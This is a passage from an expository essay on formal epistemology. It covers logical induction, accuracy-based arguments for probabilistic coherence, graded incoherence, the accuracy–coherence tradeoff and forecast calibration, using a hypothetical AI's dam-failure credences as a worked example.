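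No program can calculate in general how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in a provable sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level of credence below 1, and give a deadline after which the inductor's credence would stay above that level if the sentence was provable. We could then decide whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while also looking for a day after one of the deadlines when the credence was too low. If the sentence had no proof, its credence would settle below 1, so for some level it would be too low after the deadline. One of the two searches would therefore always succeed, but no program can decide provability in arithmetic.

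The known algorithm is also far too slow to run. To set one day's prices, it tries one candidate set of prices after another and checks each against every way of assigning true or false to the sentences in the firm's order. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and never meant the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of ideal prediction. No computer can carry out that theory, but its idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complex ones is now common in machine learning. They suggest trying something similar with logical induction, using a narrow subject, a small collection of fast traders, and approximate prices.

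An operator also can't direct the algorithm to a question that matters, such as one about the dam, because it has no way of choosing what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) add that how it revises its credences is not very transparent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two further gaps: the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and it gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task will need.

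### Claims about every number

Some of the 17 properties are impossible for any program. One is that a reasoner should approach certainty in a true generalisation, such as "every number has this property", as it sees more instances. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. A logical inductor over standard arithmetic becomes confident, for larger and larger sizes, that no proof up to that size leads to a contradiction. But if arithmetic is in fact entirely free of contradictions, the inductor's credence that it is stays below 1 for ever.

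A central complaint of Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, is that logical induction does not connect a claim about a particular number with the claim that some number has the property. As stated, this goes too far. If 12 has a property, then some number has it, and a logical inductor over a theory that includes ordinary logic must respect this in the limit, as it must any provable implication. But there is no guarantee that its credence in "some number has the property" will be no higher than the credence that the instances support. Part of what they want is therefore impossible for any computable method that is coherent in the limit.

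Their other objections concern the deductive process. Logical induction takes a set of axioms as given, without justifying them, whereas Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would like axioms to earn trust by making money on the market. They also doubt that the method extends easily beyond formal logic. Garrabrant and colleagues had partly answered this doubt by proposing that some of the basic sentences describe, for instance, the pixels of a webcam image. The axioms are the harder problem, since an inductor that starts from false axioms will become certain of their consequences.

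Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's alternative turns each ticket into a game. The holder of a ticket on "some number has the property" may swap it for a ticket on any finite list of instances, and wins if any instance on the list is true. For "every number has the property", the opponent picks the instances. Traders can then bet on claims that no observation or proof would settle. But a trader no longer has a reason to keep betting until the price equals its own credence, so it is less clear that the prices are credences.

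### From credences to decisions

Logical induction is still a reference point for work on agents that reason about each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that must prove a statement within a fixed budget before they act on it. These programs either prove a statement in time or don't, and the paper presents logical induction as one way to give them something like probabilities in between.

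A logical inductor only supplies credences, but an agent also has to act. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces the traders with hypotheses about what to do. The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then sees the reward for that option only. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

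The criterion has two requirements. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. The agent gets those grounds by repeatedly doing what the hypothesis recommends and finding that the rewards fall further and further short of the predictions.

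Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure amount, which varies, and a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that, so the agent can never reject it for failing to deliver. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, the bet earns 0.5 on average, so the agent can't reject this hypothesis either. The same holds for promises ever closer to 0.5, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.5 or the sure amount, whichever is larger. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average, which requires nearly always taking the bet when the sure amount is below 0.5 and the sure amount when it is above.

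Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet the criterion, and that agents that meet it avoid Dutch books in the long run. The theory also covers offers that depend on the agent's own choice, where perfect logical knowledge would lead to contradiction. In one such offer, a safe option pays 0.5 and a second option pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the safe one. An agent that knew in advance which option it would choose would have reason to choose the other option. An agent that meets the criterion learns to take the 0.5.

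However, this way of learning requires the agent to act on advice that may be bad. That does little harm when the agent is betting on digits of π, but an operator can't test a claim that a dam will hold by relying on it through repeated floods. Oesterheld and colleagues also say that no theory of this kind could determine what odds a reasoner should accept on a single hard question. For example, their agent must eventually treat binary digits far into the expansion of π as even bets, but it need not do so at the start.

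## What does the accuracy standard add to avoiding sure loss?

Credences fail the betting standards when a bettor could win money from them. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected in 1979 that a sure loss has no bearing on whether the beliefs behind it are true. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) tries to answer this objection with an argument for coherence based on truth alone.

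Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. An estimate can be good without being exactly right, unlike a guess, which is either right or wrong. For example, 3.27 can be a good estimate of how many hits a baseball player will get in ten at-bats, even though nobody can get 3.27 hits. Likewise, a credence of 0.8 in a true claim is more accurate than a credence of 0.6, though neither equals 1.

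Philosophers, notably Richard Pettigrew, have since refined the argument. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. What makes credences good, as credences, is their accuracy.
2. The right measure of inaccuracy is a continuous, strictly proper scoring rule.
3. It is irrational to hold credences if some alternative set is more accurate in every world, unless that alternative has the same kind of defect.
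4. On any such measure, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every world, and no coherent set has a rival that does at least as well in every world.

So rational credences are coherent.

A score is continuous if a tiny change in a credence never makes the score jump. It is strictly proper if a forecaster minimises its expected penalty only by reporting its real credence. With a credence of 0.6, a forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the penalty were the absolute difference between credence and outcome, it would expect 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65, so exaggerating would lower its expected penalty.

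### The dominance theorem

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved step 4 in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* for additive scores, which add up a separate penalty for each claim. For these scores, credences in a finite list of claims are accuracy-dominated exactly when they are incoherent.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.95 to rain tomorrow morning and 0.55 to rain at any time tomorrow. Credences of 0.6 and 0.9 would have a lower total Brier score whatever happens. They would score 0.17 instead of 0.205 if it rains in the morning, 0.37 instead of 1.105 if it rains only later, and 1.17 instead of 1.205 if it stays dry.

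For the Brier score, the proof uses the same geometry as de Finetti's theorem about Dutch books, in which worlds are points and coherent credences are their weighted averages. The total Brier score of credences q in world w is the squared distance from q to w. Let c be the coherent set nearest to an incoherent q. Then

Σ(wᵢ − qᵢ)² = Σ(wᵢ − cᵢ)² + Σ(cᵢ − qᵢ)² + 2Σ(cᵢ − qᵢ)(wᵢ − cᵢ).

The left side is q's score, and the first sum on the right is c's score. The next sum is the squared distance from q to c, which is positive. As in the proof of de Finetti's theorem, the last sum can't be negative, because c is the nearest coherent point to q. So c scores better than q in every world, by at least the squared distance between them.

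Let p be a coherent set of probabilities and x any other set. Because p is coherent, some assignment of probabilities to the worlds matches it. Under that assignment, the expected score of x is higher (worse) than p's by the squared distance between them, so x can't do at least as well as p in every world.

For other strictly proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with the expected extra penalty for reporting one set of credences when another gives the true probabilities. The rest of the proof is similar.

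For the dam figures of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, the nearest coherent credences are again about 0.0133, 0.0233 and 0.0367. If the dam stands, the AI's figures score 0.00220 and the coherent ones 0.00207. If a flood destroys the dam, the scores are 1.90220 and 1.90207. The coherent figures are better by about 0.00013 in every world, including the one with an earthquake. The gain is the same because all three worlds satisfy the addition law, so the last sum in the formula is zero.

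So even the largest sure improvement is tiny. Avoiding dominance doesn't guarantee much accuracy. Credences of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 are coherent, so nothing dominates them, but if the dam stands their penalty is 0.38, about 170 times the AI's.

### From money to truth

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* explains that de Finetti had already proved that credences avoid a sure loss exactly when they avoid Brier dominance, but that he thought of the Brier score as a practical penalty. In Joyce's account of the game, a miser receives a dollar, states a number for each claim, and later pays back the average Brier score in dollars. A miser who states 0.6 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation pays back 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. Stating 0.7 and 0.3 would save a cent either way.

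The two kinds of defect are also linked by a simple formula. Suppose some set c beats q in every world. A bettor who buys cᵢ − qᵢ tickets on each claim, at the prices in q, then earns

½ × (the improvement in Brier score + the squared distance from q to c).

Both terms are positive in every world, so the trades are a Dutch book. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) extends the equivalence between avoiding sure loss and avoiding dominance to a large class of strictly proper scores.

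If both standards are applied to the same possible worlds and nothing limits the bettor, exactly the same credences fail both. The accuracy argument changes only the reason for objecting to them. This reason applies even to an AI that owns nothing and never bets, because its credences can still be needlessly inaccurate.

The accuracy argument also avoids a gap in the betting argument, which assumes that two contracts together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Adding up penalties in an additive score relies on a similar assumption, but the theorem doesn't require additivity. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that others have extended the theorem to continuous scores that are not additive, then replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that this condition is optimal. A critic therefore has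 to challenge strict propriety or the dominance principle.

### Why use these scores?

Joyce's original argument relied on six axioms about how to measure accuracy. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher argued that two of them were implausible and that the argument failed without them. In 2009, Joyce conceded in *Accuracy and Coherence* that not all of his axioms were well justified and gave a revised argument.

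Maher thought it natural to measure inaccuracy by the absolute difference between credence and truth value. Joyce replies with the example of a fair die. Someone who gives each face a credence of 1/6 is off by 5/6 for the face that comes up and by 1/6 for each of the other five, a total of about 1.67. Someone who gives every face 0 is off by a total of 1, whichever face comes up. This measure therefore counts the second person as more accurate, even though they are certain that the die will land on no face.

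Cubing the gap has the opposite fault. A credence of 0.31 in every face then has a total penalty of about 0.48, against 0.60 for a credence of 1/6 in every face. The square is the only power of the gap that gives a strictly proper score. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it isn't a power of the gap.

Joyce argues for strict propriety on the ground that any coherent credences could be the right ones to hold, given suitable evidence. For example, someone might know the objective chance of every outcome. If the score is not strictly proper, some people in that position will expect other credences to score at least as well as the ones their evidence supports, and so will have a reason to abandon the credences they should hold.

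This may look circular, because strict propriety guarantees that every coherent reasoner expects its own credences to score best, and gives incoherent reasoners no such guarantee. Joyce's best reply is a second theorem, which doesn't assume strict propriety. It covers lists of claims of which exactly one is true, and scores that are finite, continuous and always better when credences move closer to the truth. If, under such a score, no coherent set of credences has a rival that does at least as well in every world, then every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent one. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as does the construction of prices in logical induction.

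A critic of coherence could resist this theorem by saying that some coherent credences are wrong whatever the evidence. That is much stranger than saying that incoherence is sometimes acceptable. The argument isn't neutral, because it assumes that coherent credences are always permissible, but the assumption is modest.

A dam operator might object, more practically, that errors matter more when the dam fails. Suppose the penalty on each claim counts ten times as much if the claim is true. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 would then minimise its expected penalty by reporting about 0.17, 0.24 and 0.34, so the first two would no longer add up to the third. Giving some claims more weight than others does no harm if the weights are fixed. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben Levinstein showed that if the weights vary between worlds, the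 score is no longer strictly proper and the argument for coherence fails.

Defenders reply that the importance of a claim doesn't affect how accurate a belief about it is. This seems right for the operator, who needs an honest estimate of 0.02 and can consider how bad a disaster would be when deciding whether to evacuate. But it also means that the accuracy score penalizes an error about a catastrophe no more than the same error about a picnic.

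### Different scores recommend different repairs

The theorem guarantees a better alternative for each score, but the alternative may differ from score to score. Aaron Bronfman objected that this undermines the whole argument. If no single alternative is better on every reasonable score, a reasoner can't switch to any of them without risking a worse result on some score.

The dam figures have this problem. On the logarithmic score, the nearest coherent credences are about 0.0155, 0.0232 and 0.0387. If the dam stands, their Brier score is about 0.0023, worse than the AI's 0.0022. The nearest coherent credences on the Brier score do worse than the AI's figures on the logarithmic score if a flood destroys the dam, with a penalty of 7.65 against 7.45. No coherent set beats the AI's figures in every world on both scores.

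Joyce compares this to two theories of human flourishing. On one theory, a Bostonian would be better off in Sydney but worse off in the outback town of Coober Pedy, and on the other the reverse is true. On both theories, the Bostonian would be better off somewhere in Australia, but it doesn't follow that they should simply move to Australia.

His main reply is that the objection fails if one score is correct in each context, even if nobody knows which. Some philosophers have tried to identify that score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of principles that single out the Brier score and a third that allows every additive, continuous, strictly proper score. Joyce also points out that only incoherent reasoners can know, from the properties of reasonable scores alone, that better probabilities are available.

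Bronfman's objection matters little when people use the standard to judge an AI, because a tester can choose the score before the test. It matters more if the standard is meant to tell the AI what to believe in place of its current probabilities. But even when everyone agrees on the score, a dominating alternative may be the wrong thing to believe.

Konek discusses a man called Joshua who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, yet gives credence 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. His Brier score is 0.68 however the coin lands. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way, so they dominate his. But Joyce thinks Joshua should adopt 0.2 and 0.8. Their expected score is only 0.32, even though they would score 1.28 if the coin landed heads.

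If an engineer's evidence supports 0.02 for flood and 0.03 for earthquake, the AI should likewise raise "either" to 0.05. That repair doesn't dominate the AI's figures, because it scores 0.0038 if the dam stands. Dominance shows that at least one of the AI's numbers is wrong, but identifying which one requires evidence about dams.

### Accuracy over worlds that remain open

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is not a 7. Then in every logically possible world, a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 is less accurate than a credence of 0. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, denies that this makes the credence of 0.1 irrational. A person who knows of no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be more accurate if they were certain the theorem is true, but they have no good reason to be certain.

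Dogramaci builds on Hacking's proposal that reasoners must respect a logical fact only when they know it. We can apply this idea to accuracy by comparing credences over the worlds that a reasoner has not yet ruled out, including some that are impossible. The dominance theorem still holds, because its proof requires only a list of points made of 0s and 1s, whether or not every point describes a genuine possibility.

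A reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit has ten open worlds, one for each value. Credences of 0.1 in each value are then undominated. But if the reasoner raises one of them to 0.3, the credences add up to 1.2 and are dominated, because the reasoner already knows that the digit has exactly one value.

Whether the dam figures are dominated also depends on what the AI has worked out. If it hasn't noticed how "either" relates to the separate causes, all eight combinations of true and false are possible as far as it knows, so any three credences pass. Once it notices that "either" is true exactly when at least one cause is, its credence in "either" must be from 0.03 to 0.05. Its actual credence of 0.03 just passes, since it would be correct if every failure by flood were also a failure by earthquake. The figures become dominated only when the AI recognises that the two causes exclude each other.

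Dogramaci raises this objection to a proposal by Robbie Williams, which uses the worlds that might be actual from the reasoner's own point of view. The standard would rule nothing out, because we could excuse any incoherence by saying that the reasoner must have left more worlds open. For example, if someone gives rain and snow a probability of 0.5 each but gives "rain or snow" only 0.75, we can always say that they think it might both rain and snow.

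The best answer is to decide which worlds are open without looking at the credences. Logical induction does this with its public list of proved theorems. A tester could treat a world as closed if it conflicts with anything the AI has already accepted or derived. Dogramaci's own version goes further. It applies the addition law whenever a reasoner is in a position to know that claims it has considered, or ought to have considered, exclude each other, so an AI couldn't escape the law by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion.

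The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds explain mistakes in reasoning. A chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate has the relevant information but fails to use it; the player isn't picturing an impossible game in which the move is safe. This is a good objection to impossible worlds as an account of the player's thinking, but it matters less for a test of accuracy, which needs only a list of the combinations of true and false that count as open.

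An AI that does little computation could still pass by never ruling anything out. Hacking answered a similar worry with a theorem by I. J. Good, which shows that a coherent reasoner never expects free information to make its decisions worse. The same holds for accuracy under a strictly proper score, when coherence is judged over the reasoner's open worlds. An AI with credence 0.1 that the digit is a 7 expects a Brier score of 0.09, and calculating the digit would reduce this to 0. If that improvement is worth more than the computing time, the AI should do the calculation. But Good's theorem doesn't determine how much computing time a given gain in accuracy is worth, so whoever runs the AI has to decide.

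## Does moving closer to coherence make a bounded reasoner more accurate?

The dominance theorem compares incoherent credences with fully coherent ones. A bounded reasoner with a long list of claims can usually only reduce its incoherence, not eliminate it, so it matters whether reducing it makes the credences more accurate.

In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel prove that moving closer to coherence makes a reasoner more accurate, provided the reasoner moves in the right direction. They first choose a strictly proper score. Then, for each coherent set of credences, they assume that those credences are the true probabilities and calculate how much larger the expected penalty is for reporting the reasoner's credences instead. The smallest such difference is the reasoner's degree of incoherence, and the coherent set that produces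 it is the nearest one. With the Brier score, the degree of incoherence is the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences, which is about 0.00013 for the dam figures.

Any step straight towards the nearest coherent credences then lowers the degree of incoherence and improves the score in every world. The proof covers convex scores, where the penalty for a credence midway between two others is never more than the average of their penalties. The Brier and logarithmic scores are convex.

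For the Brier score, it is easy to work out how much a step gains. Let D be the squared distance from the reasoner's credences q to the nearest coherent set c, and suppose the reasoner moves a fraction λ of the way. In world w its score improves by

2λ Σ(cᵢ − qᵢ)(wᵢ − qᵢ) − λ²D.

The sum is the bettor's profit in the proof of de Finetti's theorem. That profit is at least D in every world, so the improvement is at least λ(2 − λ)D. Moving halfway to coherence therefore guarantees three quarters of the improvement that full coherence guarantees, and moving a tenth of the way guarantees 19%.

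Moving the AI's credences about the dam halfway to coherence gives about 0.0167, 0.0267 and 0.0333. These score 0.0001 better than the AI's original figures in every world. They are also less exploitable, because the arbitrage profit falls from 0.0067 to 0.0033.

Other ways of reducing incoherence carry no such guarantee. Suppose the AI keeps its probabilities for the separate causes and raises "either" from 0.03 to 0.04, toward the 0.05 an engineer might recommend. Its degree of incoherence falls by exactly as much as before, but if the dam stands, its Brier score worsens from 0.0022 to 0.0029.

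So the reasoner has to know what the nearest coherent credences are. Finding them is at least as hard as checking whether its current credences are coherent, because the current credences are coherent exactly when they match the nearest coherent ones.

### Repairing a few claims at a time

Dragonevskiy proves a result that avoids this difficulty by requiring only local consistency, which a computer can check quickly because each check involves only a few claims. If a reasoner moves to the nearest locally consistent credences, its Brier score improves in every world by at least the squared distance it moves.

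The proof applies Predd and colleagues' argument for the Brier score to the larger set of locally consistent credences. The argument still works because this set is convex and contains every world.

Suppose eleven candidates are competing for one post, and an AI gives a probability of 0.6 to each of two favourites and 0.1 to each of the nine outsiders. If we check every pair, only the favourites fail, because their probabilities add up to 1.2. The nearest repair cuts each favourite to 0.5. The Brier score improves from 0.61 to 0.59 if a favourite gets the post, and from 1.61 to 1.39 if an outsider does. The eleven probabilities still add up to 1.9 instead of 1, so the AI is far from coherent, but it is more accurate whoever is appointed.

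Full repair would take 0.1 off every credence, leaving each favourite with 0.5 and each outsider with 0. This scores 0.50 if a favourite gets the post and 1.50 if an outsider does. The guaranteed gain is 0.11, compared with 0.02 for the pairwise repair. But if an outsider gets the post, the pairwise repair is more accurate, scoring 1.39 against 1.50.

The guarantee depends on the rules being true. If the two favourites could share the post, and both got it, lowering the credences in them would worsen the score from 0.41 to 0.59. A reasoner can therefore make its credences less accurate by adjusting them to fit a false rule.

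### Comparing two different reasoners

So far we have compared a reasoner with a repaired version of itself. People choosing between two AIs want to know whether the less incoherent one is likely to be more accurate, but they can't infer that from the theorems.

*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) gives an example in which an incoherent person is more accurate than a coherent one. One person is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives 1% to the claim that it does. Another gives 99.9% to the claim that it does and 1% to the claim that it doesn't. The first person is coherent but has a Brier score of 1.96, close to the worst possible score of 2, while the second is incoherent and scores 0.0001. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a belief like the first person's, and by one estimate the resulting delay in treatment led to about 330,000 deaths.

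Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that had compared the coherence of people's beliefs about an important decision with their accuracy. In that study, which was about screening for prostate cancer, 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, estimated how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, how often healthy men test negative, and how likely a man with a positive result is to have cancer. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was zero, and the economist with the most coherent beliefs had the least accurate ones.

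That is less surprising than it sounds, because Bayes' rule determines the last of those estimates from the other three. Anyone can be consistent by making up three numbers and calculating the fourth. One study of economists also can't show how coherence and accuracy are related across language models.

But the degree of incoherence does measure how much accuracy a reasoner could have been certain of gaining, even when we compare unrelated reasoners. Giacomo Molinari shows in *An accuracy characterisation of approximate coherence* (2024) that it equals the largest improvement in score that any alternative set of credences guarantees, whatever the truth turns out to be.

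The reasoning is the same as for the logarithmic market maker, where a trader secures the largest guaranteed profit by moving prices to the nearest coherent set. That market maker pays a trader exactly the improvement in the logarithmic score, so the 0.0026 a trader is guaranteed to make from the dam figures is also the accuracy the AI gives up.

Molinari's result also explains why the comparison works in only one direction. If one reasoner is more accurate than another in every world, it must be less incoherent, because anything that beats the better reasoner by some margin beats the worse one by more. But a less incoherent reasoner isn't necessarily more accurate. A low degree of incoherence means only that the reasoner could have gained little accuracy for certain, and the person who denied that HIV causes AIDS could have gained none for certain, despite being wrong.

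### Is it worse to forgo more?

To turn this measurement into a norm, we need a further principle, which Molinari calls Graded Accuracy Dominance. It holds that one reasoner is "in some sense epistemically better" than another if the largest amount by which any alternative dominates its credences is smaller than the largest amount for the other reasoner.

Molinari supports the principle with an example from ordinary choices. Suppose one person turns down an option that is certain to be at least 90 units better than the one they take, and another turns down an option that is certain to be at least 1 unit better. The first person may still end up with more than the second, but seems to be the worse decision maker. Molinari doesn't think this is conclusive, and he leaves the principle open. Without the principle, some comparisons of incoherence would have no bearing on which reasoner is better.

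The principle is plausible if it is about waste, because an AI that forgoes a lot of guaranteed accuracy has made errors it could have corrected without learning anything new about the world. But for a bounded reasoner, the size of an error may have little to do with how easy it was to avoid. Suppose one reasoner gives probability 0.1 to a distant digit of π being 7, when it is not, and another gives 0.9 to rain and 0.2 to no rain. The first forgoes 0.01 of guaranteed accuracy and the second only 0.005, although the second reasoner's mistake was easier to avoid.

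We can fix this by counting only worlds that the reasoner hasn't ruled out. A reasoner that hasn't ruled out either answer about the digit then forgoes nothing with a credence of 0.1, while the weather forecaster still forgoes 0.005. With that change, Graded Accuracy Dominance seems a reasonable way to compare how carelessly two reasoners have used what they know, though it can't establish which of them to believe.

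### Can a coin toss reverse the ranking?

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021), Boris Babic objects that a ranking by degree of incoherence can depend on chance. He proposes that if one person is less incoherent than another, and both respond properly to the same new evidence, the first should not end up more incoherent than the second, whatever the evidence is.

In his counterexample, two people, A and B, have credences about a coin's bias, spread over every chance of tails from 0 to 1. Coherent credences would total 1 over that range. B's total is π, and A's is infinite because A's credences grow without limit near the bias at which the coin always lands tails, so B starts closer to coherence. They toss the coin once, and each multiplies their credence in each bias by the probability of the result given that bias. If the coin lands tails, A's total is still infinite and B's is about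 1.57. If it lands heads, A's total is exactly 1 and B's is again about 1.57, so by luck A has become perfectly coherent while B has not.

However, this procedure leaves out the last step of Bayes' rule as people normally apply it, rescaling the new credences to total 1. Without that step, even a coherent person who began with equal credence in every bias would have credences that total 0.5 after one toss. So the example may reflect the updating procedure more than degrees of incoherence.

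Babic left out the rescaling on purpose. Rescaling at every update erases this kind of incoherence, and he concludes that it only matters whether credences can be rescaled, however far they were from coherence beforehand. He also points out that statisticians often use starting credences that have no finite total.

In *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021), by contrast, De Bona and Staffel look for an update that makes incoherent reasoners coherent. They imagine Jane and Clara, who both give 0.9 to a claim B but only 0.4 each to "A and B" and "B without A". If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to give A a credence of 0.5, and Clara plans to give it 0.3. Either plan would make their credences about A coherent, but Jane's fits the equal credences she gave to "A and B" and "B without A". De Bona and Staffel recommend the plan that least increases the sure loss a bettor could inflict by trading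 with the reasoner before and after she learns the new information. For someone who starts out coherent, this plan is the usual Bayesian update.

That answers the worry about luck, because two reasoners who both end up coherent can't swap places. It also means a reasoner's earlier incoherence may not affect its later credences. But a dam operator who has to act before the next piece of evidence arrives would still act on the incoherent credences.

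### When the more accurate method is less coherent

David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024) that reasoners with limited resources often have to choose between methods that favour accuracy and methods that favour coherence. One of his examples is judging which of two cities is larger.

A simple method, called "take the best", uses a list of cues such as whether a city has an airport or is a national capital. It starts with the most reliable cue and goes down the list until one cue favours one of the cities, then picks that city. The method is quick and often accurate, but a city that does well on the top cue will win however badly it does on all the others. A more cautious method waits until one city is two cues ahead. Thorstad compares them on three cities and five cues, where a higher value suggests a larger city:

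| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The take-the-best heuristic uses cue 1 to infer that C is larger than both A and B, and cue 2 to infer that B is larger than A. These inferences fit the order C, B, A.

The cautious method reaches different answers. Between A and B, cue 2 favours B, but the remaining three favour A, putting A two ahead by cue 5. Between B and C, cue 1 favours C, but the next three favour B, putting B two ahead by cue 4. Between C and A, the first two cues favour C, so the method stops before using the three that favour A. It therefore puts A above B and B above C, but also C above A. These three answers form a cycle, so they cannot all be true.

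Thorstad argues that the cautious method is likely to be more accurate, though he doesn't measure its accuracy. As the required lead grows, the method approaches a simple count of all the cues, and in many settings such counts do about as well as standard statistical models. The example proves that the cautious method can be incoherent, but the gain in accuracy is only plausible. The incoherence in this example comes from stopping early. Counting all five cues would give the order A, B, C, but it would take more work.

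### Why the theorems still hold

De Bona and Staffel ask what happens when a reasoner repairs credences it already has, while Thorstad asks which method should produce the credences in the first place, so their conclusions do not conflict.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and each method gives each of its judgements a credence of 0.9. Take-the-best is coherent but wrong about all three pairs, so its Brier score is 2.43 (lower is better). The cautious method is incoherent but right about two pairs, and scores 0.83. At most two of its three judgements can be true, so the nearest coherent credences are 2/3 in each, which score 0.67.

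De Bona and Staffel's theorem guarantees that the repair will improve the cautious method's score, as it does here from 0.83 to 0.67, whatever the true order is. If the order is C, B, A, for example, the score improves from 1.63 to 1.00. But no theorem about repairs guarantees that take the best will beat the cautious method, or the reverse. In the order C, B, A, take the best scores 0.03, which is better than the cautious method's score even after the repair.

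The theorems also leave out how much work the repair takes. With 100 cities, there are 161,700 groups of three in which a cycle might appear. That is far too many for a person to check, but a computer can check them easily, so an AI could use the cautious method and then correct the cycles. It would then mainly be trading accuracy against computing time. This works only if the AI has all its answers available together, which may not be true of an AI that answers one question at a time for different people.

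The other main source of incoherence Thorstad identifies is the use of different methods for different questions. A reasoner that chooses the best method for each question will often be more accurate than one that uses a single method, but its estimates may be inconsistent with each other. The dam figures could have arisen this way. An AI might estimate the risk of flood from rainfall records, the risk of earthquake from seismic maps, and the risk of either from the history of similar dams. Using only the history of similar dams might make the estimates coherent, but it would ignore the evidence about local rainfall and geology.

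Someone who values coherence because it improves accuracy should use the less coherent of two methods if its expected accuracy is higher, and then repair whatever incoherence they can. Thorstad is open to giving coherence more weight once a reasoner has settled on its methods, but even then he doubts that it should override every other goal.

### Does incoherence do people any harm?

Arkes and colleagues searched the psychological literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles related to money pumps, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A keeps paying to swap one for another. None of the articles documented a person who had been exploited in this way.

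They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether this cost people anything. In one of those experiments, the researchers repeatedly traded against participants who reversed their preferences, and the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds.

This is weak evidence that incoherent credences are harmless. Most of it concerns preferences rather than credences, and the people in the trading experiment seem to have become more consistent because their inconsistency was costing them money. An AI that nobody bets against doesn't get this feedback. Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of harmlessness, and very few of the studies they found had looked for harm.

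## What does calibration demand, and how can it be checked?

Unlike arbitrage profit, calibration depends on what happens after the AI has answered, so checking it takes a record of forecasts and outcomes.

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability it uses, the events it gives that probability happen with that frequency. Real forecasters always miss by some amount, so testers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). This is the average gap between each probability the forecaster used and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts made at that probability.

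Suppose the dam's operator receives a forecast of heavy rain every morning for 100 days.

| Forecast | Days | Days with heavy rain | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.16. This forecaster is overconfident, because its forecasts lie further from 0.5 than the frequencies do. The average forecast is 0.5 and it rained heavily on half the days, so comparing only these averages would miss the problem. ECE can also miss errors confined to one group of days, such as those in spring.

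### Calibrated forecasts from someone who knows nothing

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster that sees each outcome before making the next forecast is certain in advance that it will be well calibrated in the long run. He thought this had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. His concern is understandable, because coherent forecasters can and do turn out badly calibrated despite this certainty.

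No fixed rule for turning past weather into forecasts can guarantee calibration. Oakes (1985) imagined an adversary who knows the rule and sets the chance of rain to a function of the forecast that never equals the forecast. For example, the adversary could make it rain whenever the forecast is 0.5 or less and keep it dry otherwise, which gives an ECE of at least 0.5. Any such function must be discontinuous, because by Brouwer's theorem a continuous one would have a fixed point, where the forecast equals the chance of rain. Logical induction excludes traders who switch abruptly for much the same reason.

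In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that some randomised forecasting method becomes calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses against it. The adversary may know the method, but has to choose the weather before seeing which forecast the method draws. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between a 0.49 and a 0.51 chance of rain. The adversary can't arrange for rain after one forecast and not the other, so in the long run rain is about equally common after both. If it rains on more than half the days, the forecaster moves both numbers up.

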